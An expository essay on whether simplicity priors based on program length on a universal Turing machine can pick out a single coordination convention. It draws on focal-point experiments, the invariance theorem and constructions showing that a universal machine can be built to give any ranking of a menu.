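# Simplicity priors, the choice of universal Turing machine, and whether any convention is simplest for everyone

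## Coordination without communication, and simplicity as program length

A simplicity prior is a rule for assigning probabilities to possibilities before seeing any evidence, with more probability going to those that have shorter descriptions. The most general version measures an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Mathematicians developed the idea as a theory of prediction and randomness, but it also bears on a problem from game theory, in which two people who cannot communicate must choose the same one of several equally good ways of acting. If simplicity depended only on the options themselves, each person could pick the simplest and expect the other to do the same. But program length also depends on the computer that runs the program, so whether this method works depends largely on whether any one computer is canonical, meaning that the problem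 itself singles it out and every competent reasoner would arrive at it without prior agreement.

### Ten levers

Two strangers in separate rooms each face the same ten levers and pull one. If they pull the same lever, the pair earns 1 point, and otherwise it earns nothing. This game, from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, is a very simple example of a pure coordination game, in which the players share one payoff and earn it by making matching choices. The finite list of options, here the ten levers, is the menu. A convention is one of several ways of acting that work equally well provided everyone follows the same one, like driving on the left or driving on the right. "Both pull lever 3" is one of ten equally good conventions in this game.

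The payoffs give the players no reason to prefer any one of the ten levers. Shuffling the numbers on the levers in the same way in both rooms leaves every rule and payoff unchanged. A relabelling with this property is a symmetry, and the game has 10! = 3,628,800 of them, including the one that moves nothing. So any argument from the payoffs for pulling lever 3 is equally an argument for pulling lever 7. The players can only pull at random, which gives them a 10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10 chance of matching. Their expected score is 0.1 points out of a possible 1.

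Thinking harder about the partner doesn't help. If one player expects the other to pull a lever at random, every lever she could pull has the same one-in-ten chance of matching his. If she expects him to favour lever 3, she should pull it too, but he needs a reason to favour it, and the payoffs don't give him one.

Besides their payoffs, real levers have positions, and they may have numbers or colours. A label is a feature of an option, such as its name or position, that doesn't affect how the game works. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people routinely use labels to coordinate and that a theory of rational play should take labels into account. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that players pick because they expect each other to notice it and pick it. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis based an account of social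 conventions, including language, on coordination problems of Schelling's kind.

Schelling's evidence was informal. *Focal Points* (Janssen, 1997) reports that he asked people to write down a positive whole number, with a reward if they matched, and two-fifths of them wrote 1. People who didn't have to match anyone gave a wide variety of numbers. Schelling explained that there are too many candidates for a favourite number, but only one smallest number. Other choices have less basis in logic. For example, most people asked to coordinate on heads or tails say heads, although there is no logical reason to prefer it.

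In the 1990s Mehta, Starmer and Sugden ran controlled experiments along the same lines. They measured the probability that two randomly chosen participants would give the same answer, which is 1/n if people choose at random among n options. This probability was 0.80 for "name a car manufacturer", 0.79 for "name a mountain" and 0.51 for "name a year". Participants who answered without trying to match anyone matched much less often, so the others were evidently thinking about their partners. But no question reached 1, and two people from the same city and school system can draw on much shared knowledge that strangers would lack.

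An example of Michael Bacharach's, which Janssen also sets out, shows how much players need to share. Two players must pick the same one of ten wooden blocks. Two are yellow and eight are red, and one of the red blocks has a wavy grain that careful observers will notice. A player who notices only colour does best to pick a yellow block, and will match half the time. The wavy block is unique, but picking it fails if the partner has missed the grain. Suppose the partner notices the grain with probability v. If everyone who notices it picks the wavy block, a player who does so matches with probability v. If everyone picks yellow, the probability is 1/2. The wavy block is therefore the better choice only when v is above 1/2. An option's uniqueness helps only if both players use the description that makes it unique.

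David Gauthier proposed that rational players should "seek salience", meaning they should choose whichever option stands out. Margaret Gilbert objected that when there are only two options, "seek the non-salient" works equally well if both players follow it. The players therefore still need a way to choose between the two rules.

Researchers in artificial intelligence meet the same problem as zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating at the first meeting with a partner that someone else built or trained independently. Hu and colleagues imagine several firms whose self-driving cars must deal with one another in novel traffic. The firms may agree beforehand on a general learning rule, but they cannot coordinate on the strategies it produces, and the cars get no practice together. In this strict version the partners share no labels at all. (The paper also has a variant in which one lever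 pays a little less than the rest.)

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, keep the same division: players may agree on a rule that mentions no particular game, but may not share strategies. They restore the labels by describing small games in words to language models. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces the payoff by 5, or signal for free by switching a light on or leaving it off. "On means cat" and "on means dog" would each earn 10 if both players followed it. Since Alice can't know which one Bob has in mind, the sensible move is to remove the wall and take a sure 5.

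Pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, produced reasoning in which "light on = dog" was "the natural convention". Greater capability did not reliably help, since the newer GPT-5.6 Sol paid for the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

### Universal machines and their programs

The number 1 works as a coordination point in Schelling's example because "the smallest" is a short description that fits exactly one number. To compare descriptions across any kind of options, we need a language to write them in and a way to measure their length. In the 1960s, three people independently proposed using computer programs for this.

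Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher looking for a completely general theory of inductive reasoning, circulated a report in 1960. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) then derived prior probabilities from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print a given sequence. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov came to the idea from information theory and randomness. His 1965 paper appeared in English as *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968). The third was Gregory Chaitin, a student in New York. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Chaitin (2007) recalls that the idea came together while he was reading about matching pennies, a game where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so any predictable choice loses.

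Solomonoff published before Kolmogorov, but according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011), his papers drew little attention until Kolmogorov began referring to them in 1968. By then the credit was starting to go to others, and the idea became known as "Kolmogorov complexity". According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin supplied the rigorous framework around 1970.

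The computer is an idealised one that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Most Turing machines do one job, but a universal machine can run any other computer's programs once it has a suitable translator. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) suggest thinking of a universal machine as an ordinary computer whose memory can grow as needed. There are infinitely many universal machines, because there are infinitely many ways to encode one machine as input for another. A reasoner's reference machine is the universal machine on which that reasoner measures program length.

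One technical point matters more than it first appears to. A universal machine receives the description of some other machine and then an input for it, all in one run of 0s and 1s. Where does the description stop? *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives a neat cure: announce the length first. Take the description 10110. It has five bits, and five in binary is 101, which has three digits. So write three 1s as a tally, a 0 to close the tally, then 101, then the description itself:

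111 0 101 10110

The machine reads from the left, counts three 1s, reads the next three digits as "five", reads five more bits and then stops. A program is self-delimiting if the machine can find its end in this way, without a separate end marker, and no such program is the beginning of another.

Chaitin adopted self-delimiting programs in 1974 because he wanted to join subroutines end to end without adding bits to mark the joins. Probability gives another reason. Solomonoff's first thought was to give each string of n bits the weight 2^(−n). There are 2^n such strings, so every length contributes a total of 1, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Self-delimiting programs avoid this. A run of coin tosses can begin with at most one of them, so their weights are the probabilities of events that exclude each other, and the total cannot exceed 1. (Mathematicians call this Kraft's inequality.)

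### A thousand zeros and a thousand tosses

The description length of an object x on the universal machine U is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U output x:

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A short program equivalent to "print 1000 zeros" can produce a string of a thousand zeros, and the only part of the program that grows with the string is the number. In binary, 1000 takes ten digits. Making the number self-delimiting adds a few bits. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the bound log n + 2 log log n, about 17 bits here, plus a fixed overhead for the instruction to print.

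If you toss a fair coin a thousand times and write down the result, a program can always print that string by quoting it in full, which takes roughly 1,000 bits. Almost certainly, no program can do much better. Shen (2014) explains why in *Algorithmic information theory* with a counting argument. There are fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, and each prints at most one string, but there are 2^1000 possible strings. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

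If these two strings were a menu, the zeros would be the simplest option by more than 900 bits on any machine with a modest overhead. The margin is this difference in description length between the simplest and next-simplest options.

The definition has two drawbacks. First, no algorithm can compute K_U(x) for every x. One can search for shorter programs, and a file compressor gives an upper limit, but in general one can't tell whether a still shorter program exists. Second, the definition ignores running time, so a short program that takes a billion years to run still counts as short. Kolmogorov called this second drawback an important disadvantage of his own concept.

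### From lengths to probabilities and hypotheses

Suppose a universal machine gets its program from coin tosses. The chance that the tosses begin with a particular program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). Adding up over every program that prints x gives the Solomonoff prior of x:

P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summing over all p with U(p) = x

If the shortest program for the thousand zeros has 40 bits, their prior is at least 2^(−40), about one in a trillion. A typical record of a thousand tosses has a far smaller prior, somewhere near 2^(−1000). The priors of all strings add up to less than 1 because some programs run forever without finishing an output. Levin showed that the negative logarithm of a string's prior differs from its self-delimiting description length by at most a constant, so the shortest program contributes a substantial share of that prior. To predict how a sequence will continue, researchers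 use a closely related sum that includes every program whose output merely starts with x.

Statisticians have a more practical descendant. Minimum description length, or MDL, is the work of Jorma Rissanen, who by his own account (as Gács and Vitányi relate) started from Solomonoff and applied the idea to classical statistics. Given data D, it selects the hypothesis H with the smallest value of

L(H) + L(D|H)

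where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data encoded with its help. Say the data are a thousand bits of which exactly 100, scattered about, are ones. The costs of the hypotheses below are made up for the example; the costs of the data follow from counting the strings that each hypothesis allows.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data, given it | Total |
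|---|---|---|---|
| Any string of 1,000 bits | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| A string of 1,000 bits with exactly 100 ones | 40 | 465 | 505 |
| This very string, quoted in full | 1,020 | 0 | 1,020 |

The middle hypothesis gives by far the shortest total description. It is 20 bits longer than the first because it states a regularity, but that regularity shortens the encoding of the data by 535 bits. The hypothesis that quotes the string leaves nothing more to encode, but only because it already contains all the data.

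### The invariance theorem

Every quantity so far depends on a choice of machine or code. Shen points out how bad this could be: for any string whatever, one can design a language in which a single bit is a program for it. The standard reassurance is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each proved in some form. For any two universal machines U and V there is a number c(U,V) such that, for every x,

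K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c(U,V)

To prove this, we use the fact that U is universal, so some string of bits r makes it behave like V. When U is given this translator r followed by any program p for V, it prints whatever V would have printed from p. Putting r in front of the shortest program for x on V therefore gives a program for x on U that is longer by exactly the length of r. That length is the constant c(U,V), the number of extra bits U needs to run programs written for V. If the translator has 2,000 bits and V can print some novel from a 900,000-bit program, then U can print it from a program of at most 902,000 bits, and the same 2,000 extra bits are enough for any other book. Swapping the two machines gives a second constant, c(V,U), and the two description lengths of an object never differ by more than the larger constant.

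Kolmogorov called this the fundamental theorem and meant it for amounts of information so large that the constant is negligible. He supposed that "reasonable" choices of machine would give estimates differing by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which is close enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*. But the theorem does not guarantee that two machines will rank a pair of short strings in the same order.

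## The proposal to choose the simplest convention

Suppose two players face the same menu of conventions, with no prior agreement. Her reference machine is U and his is V. Under the proposal, she works out K_U(x) for every option x and follows the convention with the smallest value, and he does the same with K_V. If the same option has the smallest value on both machines, the players are certain to match, however long the menu is. With the ten levers, that would raise the expected score from 0.1 to 1.

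The argument needs five premises, and each one is open to its own objection.

1. *Each player ranks the options by description length.* People may rank them by something else, such as familiarity. A player who looks for the simplest option among people who look for the best-known one will match them only when the two coincide.
2. *One option comes first.* Two options may have equally short programs. Options that differ only in name are a harder case, because the rules and payoffs give a program nothing to tell them apart by.
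3. *The same option comes first for both players.* The invariance theorem leaves two machines free to rank short descriptions differently, so objections about the choice of universal machine are aimed here.
4. *Each player expects the other to reason this way.* "Choose the most complex" would work equally well on many menus if both players followed it, as Gilbert pointed out about seeking the non-salient.
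5. *Both players can carry out the ranking.* No algorithm computes description length in general, so real players need a substitute, and their substitutes may differ.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) draws similar requirements from the literature on focal points. It gives each equilibrium a salience score for how strongly that equilibrium stands out to a player. To guarantee a unique focal point, the players need the same scores, the same way of transforming them and the same conventions for breaking ties. The proposal amounts to using −K_U(x) as the score, so it has all of these requirements too.

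Gilbert's argument against the premise about expectations, as Geurts (2015) sets it out in *Common salience*, grants that one option stands out for both players and that both know this. The first player still has a reason to choose it only if she expects the second to choose it, and he has a reason only if he expects her to. This regress never reaches an independent reason, and the same problem arises if "is simplest" replaces "stands out". Geurts replies that this standard of rationality is too strict, because people reason only so far and it is rational to take one another's limits into account. If the second player is going to pick the simplest option without further thought, the first should pick it too. That seems right, but her expectation then depends on what she knows about the other player, which she can't work out from the options alone.

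### Picking, drawing and reading a record

Players could use description length in at least three ways. Most directly, they could pick the option with the shortest program. They could also draw an option at random from the Solomonoff prior, restricted to the menu, which makes simpler options more likely. If they have all watched the same past behaviour, they could apply minimum description length to that record and do what the best hypothesis predicts.

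Drawing does worse than picking when the players agree about simplicity. Say four options have shortest programs of 10, 12, 13 and 13 bits on both machines. If we count only those programs, the options' probabilities are 2/3, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/12. Two players who draw independently match with probability

(2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/12)² + (1/12)² ≈ 0.49

Two players who both pick the simplest option always match. If one player knows that the other is drawing an option at random, she does best to pick the simplest option, which matches his draw two-thirds of the time. He could reason the same way about her, so players who begin by drawing have a reason to switch to picking the simplest option.

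Drawing works better than picking the shortest program when the options rank differently on the two machines. Suppose the first option's program has 10 bits on her machine and 11 on his, while the second option's has 11 bits on hers and 10 on his. If both players pick the shortest program, they never match. If they draw, she chooses the first option with probability 2/3 and he chooses it with probability 1/3, so they match 4/9 of the time, slightly less than the 1/2 they would get by each tossing a coin.

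A shared record gives the players something else to describe. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) studies a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round the players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled. They can only guess in the first round, but if they match, they can match again by both repeating their lever or both switching. Either plan earns an average of 0.5 points over the whole game if both players follow it. If one repeats and the other switches, they fail to match in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and the average falls to −0.5.

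After a single successful round, minimum description length favors whichever is shorter of "both keep the same lever" and "both change levers every round", because the round fits both hypotheses equally well and takes the same number of bits to encode under each. "Keep" is plausibly shorter, since it needs no instruction to change anything. Twenty rounds on the left lever would rule out the alternating hypothesis. "Left for twenty rounds, then right" would still fit as well as "always left", but it needs extra bits to specify the number twenty.

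Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to explain why people follow precedent. Janssen discusses a 1990 analysis by Crawford and Haller in which players who have coordinated once repeat what worked. He points out that with two options, switching is just as efficient, and nothing in the game distinguishes repeating from switching. With three options the difficulty disappears, because a player who wants to switch has two other options and can't tell which one the partner will choose.

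### The case for simplicity

At most 1,023 objects can have programs of fewer than ten bits, by the same counting argument that rules out short programs for most records of coin tosses. So if an option has a very short description, few others can have one as short.

This scarcity also partly answers Gilbert when the menu is open-ended. If the players may name any positive whole number, "choose the simplest" picks out the number, or the few numbers, with the shortest program. "Choose the most complex" picks out nothing, because there is always another number that needs more bits. But a finite menu has a most complex end as well as a simplest one, and when there are only two options, "choose the most complex" is as definite as "choose the simplest".

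Treutlein and colleagues consider simplicity in one passage, as a way to break ties. They prove that a learning rule with a suitable tie-breaker is optimal for a formal version of coordination without labels, but they find this unsatisfying because the tie-breaker can be completely arbitrary. They suggest that it might come from natural biases that all the players share, "such as a simplicity bias", which could justify repeating a lever that has worked. They don't say how to measure simplicity. They propose that players in a fair test should be free to share high-level ideas but not parameters, random seeds or code, and they admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. A preference for simplicity looks like an idea the players could share, but the reference machine that turns it into a ranking looks much more like code.

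The forum post *Are shelling points the occam's razor of mechanism design?* also suggests that simplicity is a good explanation of why people converge on a solution, and asks for clear counterexamples. Experiments on people provide several.

### What people choose when they need to match

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put the same open questions to people under two sets of instructions. Some could answer however they wished. The others were told that each had a randomly chosen partner in the room, whose identity they would never learn, and that their objective was to give the same answer as that partner. Geurts reports the most common answers:

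| Name any... | Answering freely | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| positive number | 7 (11.4%), 2 (10.2%), 10 (5.7%), 1 (4.5%) | 1 (40.0%), 7 (14.4%), 10 (13.3%), 2 (11.1%) |
| year | 1971 (8.0%), 1990 (6.8%), 2000 (6.8%) | 1990 (61.1%), 2000 (11.1%), 1969 (5.6%) |
| colour | blue (38.6%), red (33.0%), green (12.5%) | red (58.9%), blue (27.8%) |
| flower | rose (35.2%), daffodil (13.6%), daisy (10.2%) | rose (66.7%), daisy (13.3%), daffodil (6.7%) |

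The numbers are the best evidence for the proposal. Hardly anyone says 1 when free to say anything, but nearly nine times as many say it when they need to match. Counting only the four numbers in the table, two random participants have a 21% chance of matching under the second set of instructions, against 3% under the first.

In Janssen's summary, Mehta and colleagues distinguish three ways people might arrive at an answer. With primary salience, people give whatever comes to mind first. With secondary salience, they give what they expect to come to their partner's mind first. With Schelling salience, they look for a selection rule that would probably lead both players to the same answer if both used it. (*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sorts language models' explanations in much the same way.) Primary and secondary salience don't explain why 1 was popular, because people who said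 what came to mind would have said 7 more often than 1, and so would people who correctly guessed what came to others' minds. "Take the smallest" is a very short rule that leads to 1.

The other questions fit less well. In decimal notation 2000 has a shorter description than 1990, because it is just a 2 and three zeros, yet more than five times as many people chose 1990. A later experiment suggests that people name the current year. Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021), in *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant in solving pure coordination*, asked Swiss soldiers the year question in two waves, and the most common answer was 2016 in the first and 2017 in the second. "The current year" is a short description for anyone with a calendar, but a universal machine doesn't have one built in. When people try to match on a colour, red overtakes blue. "Red" is the shorter word in English,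 but in French "rouge" is longer than "bleu".

According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, researchers have widely replicated and extended Schelling's informal results, starting with Mehta and colleagues in 1994. The finding that people match far more often than chance has held up well, but the evidence for the popularity of 1 is weaker. Gächter and colleagues recruited 308 soldiers and showed each a photograph of a partner, who was either a classmate from their training course or someone they had probably never met. A match on the number question was worth 30 Swiss francs. The number 1 was the most common answer in three of the four groups, but with only 15% to 23% of the answers, and 7 was the most common in the fourth, with 22%. Each group gave between 20 and 32 different numbers, and two soldiers from the same group would have matched less than a tenth of the time.

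Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017), in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, found that the most common answer can change when people choose from a menu, which is more awkward for the proposal. They had 100 students at the University of East Anglia play matching games in sixteen categories, sometimes with a free choice and sometimes with a menu of the five most popular answers from a pilot. When students could choose any positive number, the most common answer was 1, and two random students would have matched 18% of the time. When they chose from the menu 10, 1, 7, 5, 2, the most common answer was 10, and the matching rate was 27%.

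The number 1 was also on that menu but wasn't the most popular choice. Description length can't produce this reversal, because K_U(x) depends only on x and the machine. If 1 has the shortest program of all the positive numbers, it has the shortest program on every menu that includes it. The other options had changed, and on this menu 10 is the largest number and the only one with two digits. When the researchers estimated which rules would best reproduce the choices, they attributed about two-thirds of the choices from this menu to picking the odd one out. In other categories, the most popular choice similarly changed from London to Norwich (where the university is), from Ford to Ferrari, and from iron to gold.

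Defenders of the proposal could measure each option's simplicity relative to the menu, by the length of the shortest program that picks out the option when given the whole list. "The largest" is then as good a description as "the smallest", so 10 can be about as simple as 1. But a program that has the list can pick out any of five numbers by its rank, using three bits plus some fixed overhead. The simplest option can therefore be shorter to describe than the next by no more than that amount, and small differences between the players' machines could reverse the order.

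### Grand Central Station

Schelling also asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a place, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues suggest that the station is prominent, in the sense that it tops a natural ranking, since more people pass through it in a day than through other places. Is it also simple?

New York's land area is about 780 square kilometres, or 78,000 squares with sides of 100 metres. A program that already contains the grid can specify any square with a 17-bit number. The station's square takes as many bits to specify as a car park's, and a square whose number happens to be round can be described in fewer. For a New Yorker, "the main station" is enough without the grid, because the listener already knows the city, its trains and how people there arrange to meet. The description is short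 only because of that knowledge, which a stranger to the culture would have to be given.

An option can therefore be simple or salient without being both. Salience depends on what people notice and expect others to notice, while description length is the length of the shortest program that prints the option on a particular machine. The number 131,072 has a very short program because it equals 2^17, but most people would see six arbitrary digits. Bacharach's block with the wavy grain is easy to describe, but choosing it doesn't help two people coordinate if one of them hasn't looked closely enough to notice the grain. Grand Central is an obvious meeting place to millions of people, but it has no short description on a machine without built-in information about New York.

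More shared knowledge doesn't always help, either. In one task set by Gächter and colleagues, paired soldiers had to pick the same slice of a pie divided into three, with equal payoffs and one slice coloured white. In the first wave, the matching probability was 0.52 for soldiers paired with someone they were unlikely to know, and 0.40 for those paired with a classmate after weeks of living in the same academy. The researchers had anticipated that closeness might impair coordination by giving people more options to regard as salient, but they caution that their results need replication.

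### Simplicity for an observer

One response is to put the knowledge into the machine. Psychologists have long suspected that minds favour simple descriptions, and Nick Chater asked in the title of a 1999 paper whether the search for simplicity is "a fundamental cognitive principle". The French cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles has built a theory of human interest on the idea. In *SimplicityTheory* (Dessalles, 2008), an event attracts attention when it is easier to describe than to produce:

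unexpectedness = generation complexity − description complexity

Generation complexity is the number of bits needed to specify everything that had to happen for the event to occur, given how the observer thinks the world works. Suppose you wander at random through five crossroads, with three ways onward at each, and arrive at my door. Your route takes 5 × log₂ 3 ≈ 7.9 bits to specify. Description complexity is the length of the shortest description that distinguishes the event from all others. If I can describe my own door in 2 bits (a made-up figure), the unexpectedness of your arrival is the difference, 5.9 bits. Arriving at some other door in the street might well have zero unexpectedness, because describing that door takes as many bits as specifying the route to it.

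The description has to pick out one particular thing. In Dessalles's example, "a window" is easy to describe, but that window over there is complex because it looks like all the others and we need extra information to single it out. Similarly, "a lever" is a short description, but specifying one of the ten levers takes another 3.3 bits, whichever lever it is.

Dessalles measures description complexity on what he calls an observation machine, which can draw on all of the observer's knowledge and mental abilities. The machine has limited resources, which makes the measure computable. On this theory, Grand Central is simple for New Yorkers, the current year is simple for anyone who knows the date, and 131,072 is simple for programmers who know their powers of two. Three seemingly separate kinds of focal point (the smallest number, the current year and the best-known station) therefore have a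 common feature, which is that they are simple for the observer.

This explains focal points only if we can find out what is in the machine without inferring it from people's choices. If people choose red and we conclude that red must be simple for them, we have only redescribed their choice. Mehta and colleagues warned that "salience" may likewise provide "nothing more than an ex post rationalization". Janssen makes a related complaint that Bacharach's theory can accommodate almost any choice unless we can measure, independently of people's choices, how likely they are to notice a feature.

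Hargreaves Heap and colleagues give an example of a separate measurement. In a second experiment, they asked 198 other students to apply seven rules to the same sixteen categories, for example by naming the best-known car manufacturer, their favourite or the odd one out. They checked how often someone following each rule would have matched the players in the first experiment. When players could name any sport, naming the best known would have matched 86% of the time, and naming the odd one out 6%. Simplicity wasn't among the seven rules, but researchers could test it in the same way. They might ask one group to identify each option to a stranger in as few words as possible, and see whether a second group, when trying to match, picks the options with the shortest descriptions.

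Even if simplicity passed that test, it would have been measured on machines that already contain a calendar, a native language and a map of New York. Two people who grew up in the same place have similar machines because they have learned similar things, and the proposal relies on that similarity when it assumes that the same option comes first for both players. Simplicity theory can describe how people use a common background to coordinate, but it gives two strangers no reason to expect their machines to be alike.

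## When two machines agree on which option is simplest

The invariance theorem limits how much one object's description length can change between two machines. The proposal requires a guarantee that the option with the shortest program on her machine also has the shortest program on his. That ranking depends on at least two description lengths, and both can change.

### How large the margin must be

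The derivation below starts from the theorem itself and not from a published account. Suppose option a is the simplest on her machine U, and b is any other option on the menu. His machine V can run U's programs at an extra cost of c(V,U) bits, so a can't be much longer on V than it is on U:

K_V(a) ≤ K_U(a) + c(V,U)

U can also run V's programs, at an extra cost of c(U,V) bits. If b had a very short program on V, it would therefore have a fairly short one on U too. This puts a floor under b's length on V:

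K_V(b) ≥ K_U(b) − c(U,V)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

K_V(b) − K_V(a) ≥ [K_U(b) − K_U(a)] − [c(U,V) + c(V,U)]

The first bracket is never smaller than a's margin on U. So if that margin is greater than c(U,V) + c(V,U), option a is certain to be the simplest on V as well. If the margin is equal to or less than that sum, the inequalities allow b to be as simple as a on V, or simpler, though a may still be the simplest.

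Suppose the shortest program for a on U is 300 bits long, and the shortest for b, the next simplest option, is 315 bits long, a margin of 15 bits. The table shows the results for two pairs of lengths for the programs that translate between the machines.

| c(U,V) | c(V,U) | Length of a on V | Length of b on V | Result on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | at most 306 | at least 310 | a leads by at least 4 bits |
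| 100 | 120 | at most 420 | at least 215 | b could lead by as much as 205 bits |

In the first row the constants add up to 11 bits, so a margin of 15 bits guarantees that the two machines agree. In the second they add up to 220 bits, so the same margin doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) calls this the obvious main weakness of invariance, since the constant exists for every pair of machines but can be arbitrarily large.

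The same condition applies to players who compare Solomonoff priors, with multiplication in place of addition. Switching from U to V can lower a's prior by a factor of at most 2^c(V,U) and raise b's by a factor of at most 2^c(U,V). If the two constants are 5 and 6 bits, a stays ahead if it is more than 2^11 = 2,048 times as probable as b on U. If they are 100 and 120 bits, the threshold is 2^220, a 67-digit number.

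Even when the condition holds, the two players may not be equally sure of each other. Suppose translating between their machines takes 5 bits in one direction and 6 in the other, for a total of 11. If she sees a margin of 15 bits, she knows that a comes first for him too. He may see a margin of only 4 bits, which is less than 11, so he can't rule out that b comes first on her machine, although it doesn't. They still match if he just follows the rule. If he wants to be sure of her choice before he makes his own, her margin has to be more than 22 bits, because only then is his certain to be more than 11. If she also wants to be sure that he is sure, she needs more than 33, and each further level of assurance adds 11.

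The players also have to know the lengths of the programs that translate between their machines, or at least an upper bound on them. A player who knew exactly which machine her partner used could try to work out his ranking directly. The margin condition is more useful to players who know only that their machines are similar.

### Small menus have small margins

Suppose both players hold the same menu in the same order, and each measures an option by the shortest program that picks it out of the list. (A shared order is already a label.) As with the menu of five numbers, a program can then pick out any option by its place in the list. Let r be the length, on U, of the routine that does this. With N items, the position takes log₂ N bits, rounded up. The program doesn't have to announce how many bits the position takes, because it can work that out from the length of the list. So every option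 has a program of at most about

log₂ N + r

bits, and no option can lead another by more than that. For ten levers the limit is 4 bits plus the routine.

The routine is short in any practical programming language. In Python, if m is the list of levers, m[6] picks out the seventh, because Python counts from zero. Those four characters take up 32 bits in the usual encoding, and four characters are also enough to pick out any of the other nine levers. So the simplest lever can't be more than 32 bits simpler than the next simplest.

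A longer menu doesn't raise this limit. On any menu, m[0] and m[1] pick out the first two options, and at least one of those isn't the simplest. So the next simplest option never needs more than four characters. This is a stronger limit than the one from log₂ N, which grows slowly with the menu.

Translators are much longer. An interpreter for one everyday programming language, written in another, commonly runs to thousands of lines. Even the hundreds of bits that Kolmogorov expected between "reasonable" machines are several times the largest margin available here. The theorem can show that two machines agree on the simplest of ten levers only if the two translators together are shorter than about 32 bits. In practice, the machines would have to be near-copies, such as two versions of one language that differ by a single command.

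Larger margins are possible if the players ignore the list and describe each option from scratch, but only when the options are long. A thousand zeros are simpler than a thousand coin tosses by more than 900 bits. Subtracting the 100 and 120 bits needed to translate between the players' machines leaves at least 680, so the theorem guarantees that the zeros are simpler for both players. (If both strings are on a list that the program can use, "the second one" is a short description of the coin tosses, and the margin becomes small.) Ignoring the list doesn't help with levers, sides of the road or light switches, because their descriptions are short either way. For example, a short program can quote any number from 1 to 10.

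In a small game, the theorem can therefore guarantee that two machines agree on the simplest lever only if the machines are almost the same. Two independently designed machines might still agree, but the theorem gives the players no reason to expect it.

### Any option can come first

A better proof of the theorem couldn't close this gap. Shen's point that a single bit can be a program for any string holds for universal machines too, as Rathmanner and Hutter note, and the construction takes two lines. Choose any option x and any universal machine U, and define a new machine V by

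V(1) = x

V(0y) = U(y)

V reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 1, V prints x and stops. If it is 0, V runs the rest of the program, y, as U would.

V is universal because U is. For any machine T, U has a translator that lets it run T's programs, and putting a 0 in front of that translator lets V run them too. V's programs are also self-delimiting if U's are, because the program 1 isn't the beginning of any program that starts with 0, and adding a 0 to the front of each of U's programs doesn't make one of them the beginning of another.

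On V, the shortest program for x is one bit long. The shortest program for every other object is exactly one bit longer than on U, so it has at least two bits. Suppose x is lever 7, and the shortest programs on U are 8 bits for lever 1 and 12 bits for lever 7. On V they are 9 bits and 1 bit, so the order is reversed, even though V is as universal as U.

This example also tests the margin condition. V can run any of U's programs with 1 extra bit. The overhead for running any of V's programs on U is at least K_U(x) − 1 bits, because x needs K_U(x) bits on U and only 1 on V. The two overheads therefore add up to at least K_U(x). No rival's program on U can be shorter than x's by that much, since it takes at least one bit itself. So no rival to x ever meets the condition, which is correct because x is simpler than every rival on V.

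A small extension produces any ranking of a finite menu. For ten levers, write the desired order and let V run these programs:

- 1 prints the lever that is to come first
- 01 prints the second
- 001 prints the third, and so on, with one more 0 each time
- ten 0s followed by y run y as a program for U

The levers now have description lengths of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 bits, in the chosen order. Programs inherited from U can't give any lever a shorter description, because they are all now at least 11 bits long. So for each of the 10! possible rankings of the levers, some universal machine orders them that way by simplicity. Everything else takes 10 more bits to describe than it did on U.

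Making all ten levers tie is just as easy. Let a 1 followed by a four-bit position print the lever at that position, and let five 0s followed by y run y on U. Each lever then has a description length of exactly 5 bits, so "pick the simplest" does not determine which lever to choose.

### Priors are as flexible as rankings

Players who draw from a Solomonoff prior have the same freedom. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) write that universal priors can take arbitrary values on sequences of any fixed length. They cite *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which proves a lemma showing how. A prior is universal if it gives some positive weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class that includes all the computable ones. If you mix a universal prior with any one hypothesis from that class,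 every hypothesis keeps some positive weight, so the mixture is universal too. The weights in the mixture can be as lopsided as you like, and Leike and Hutter use 0.999 for the added hypothesis and 0.001 for the original prior.

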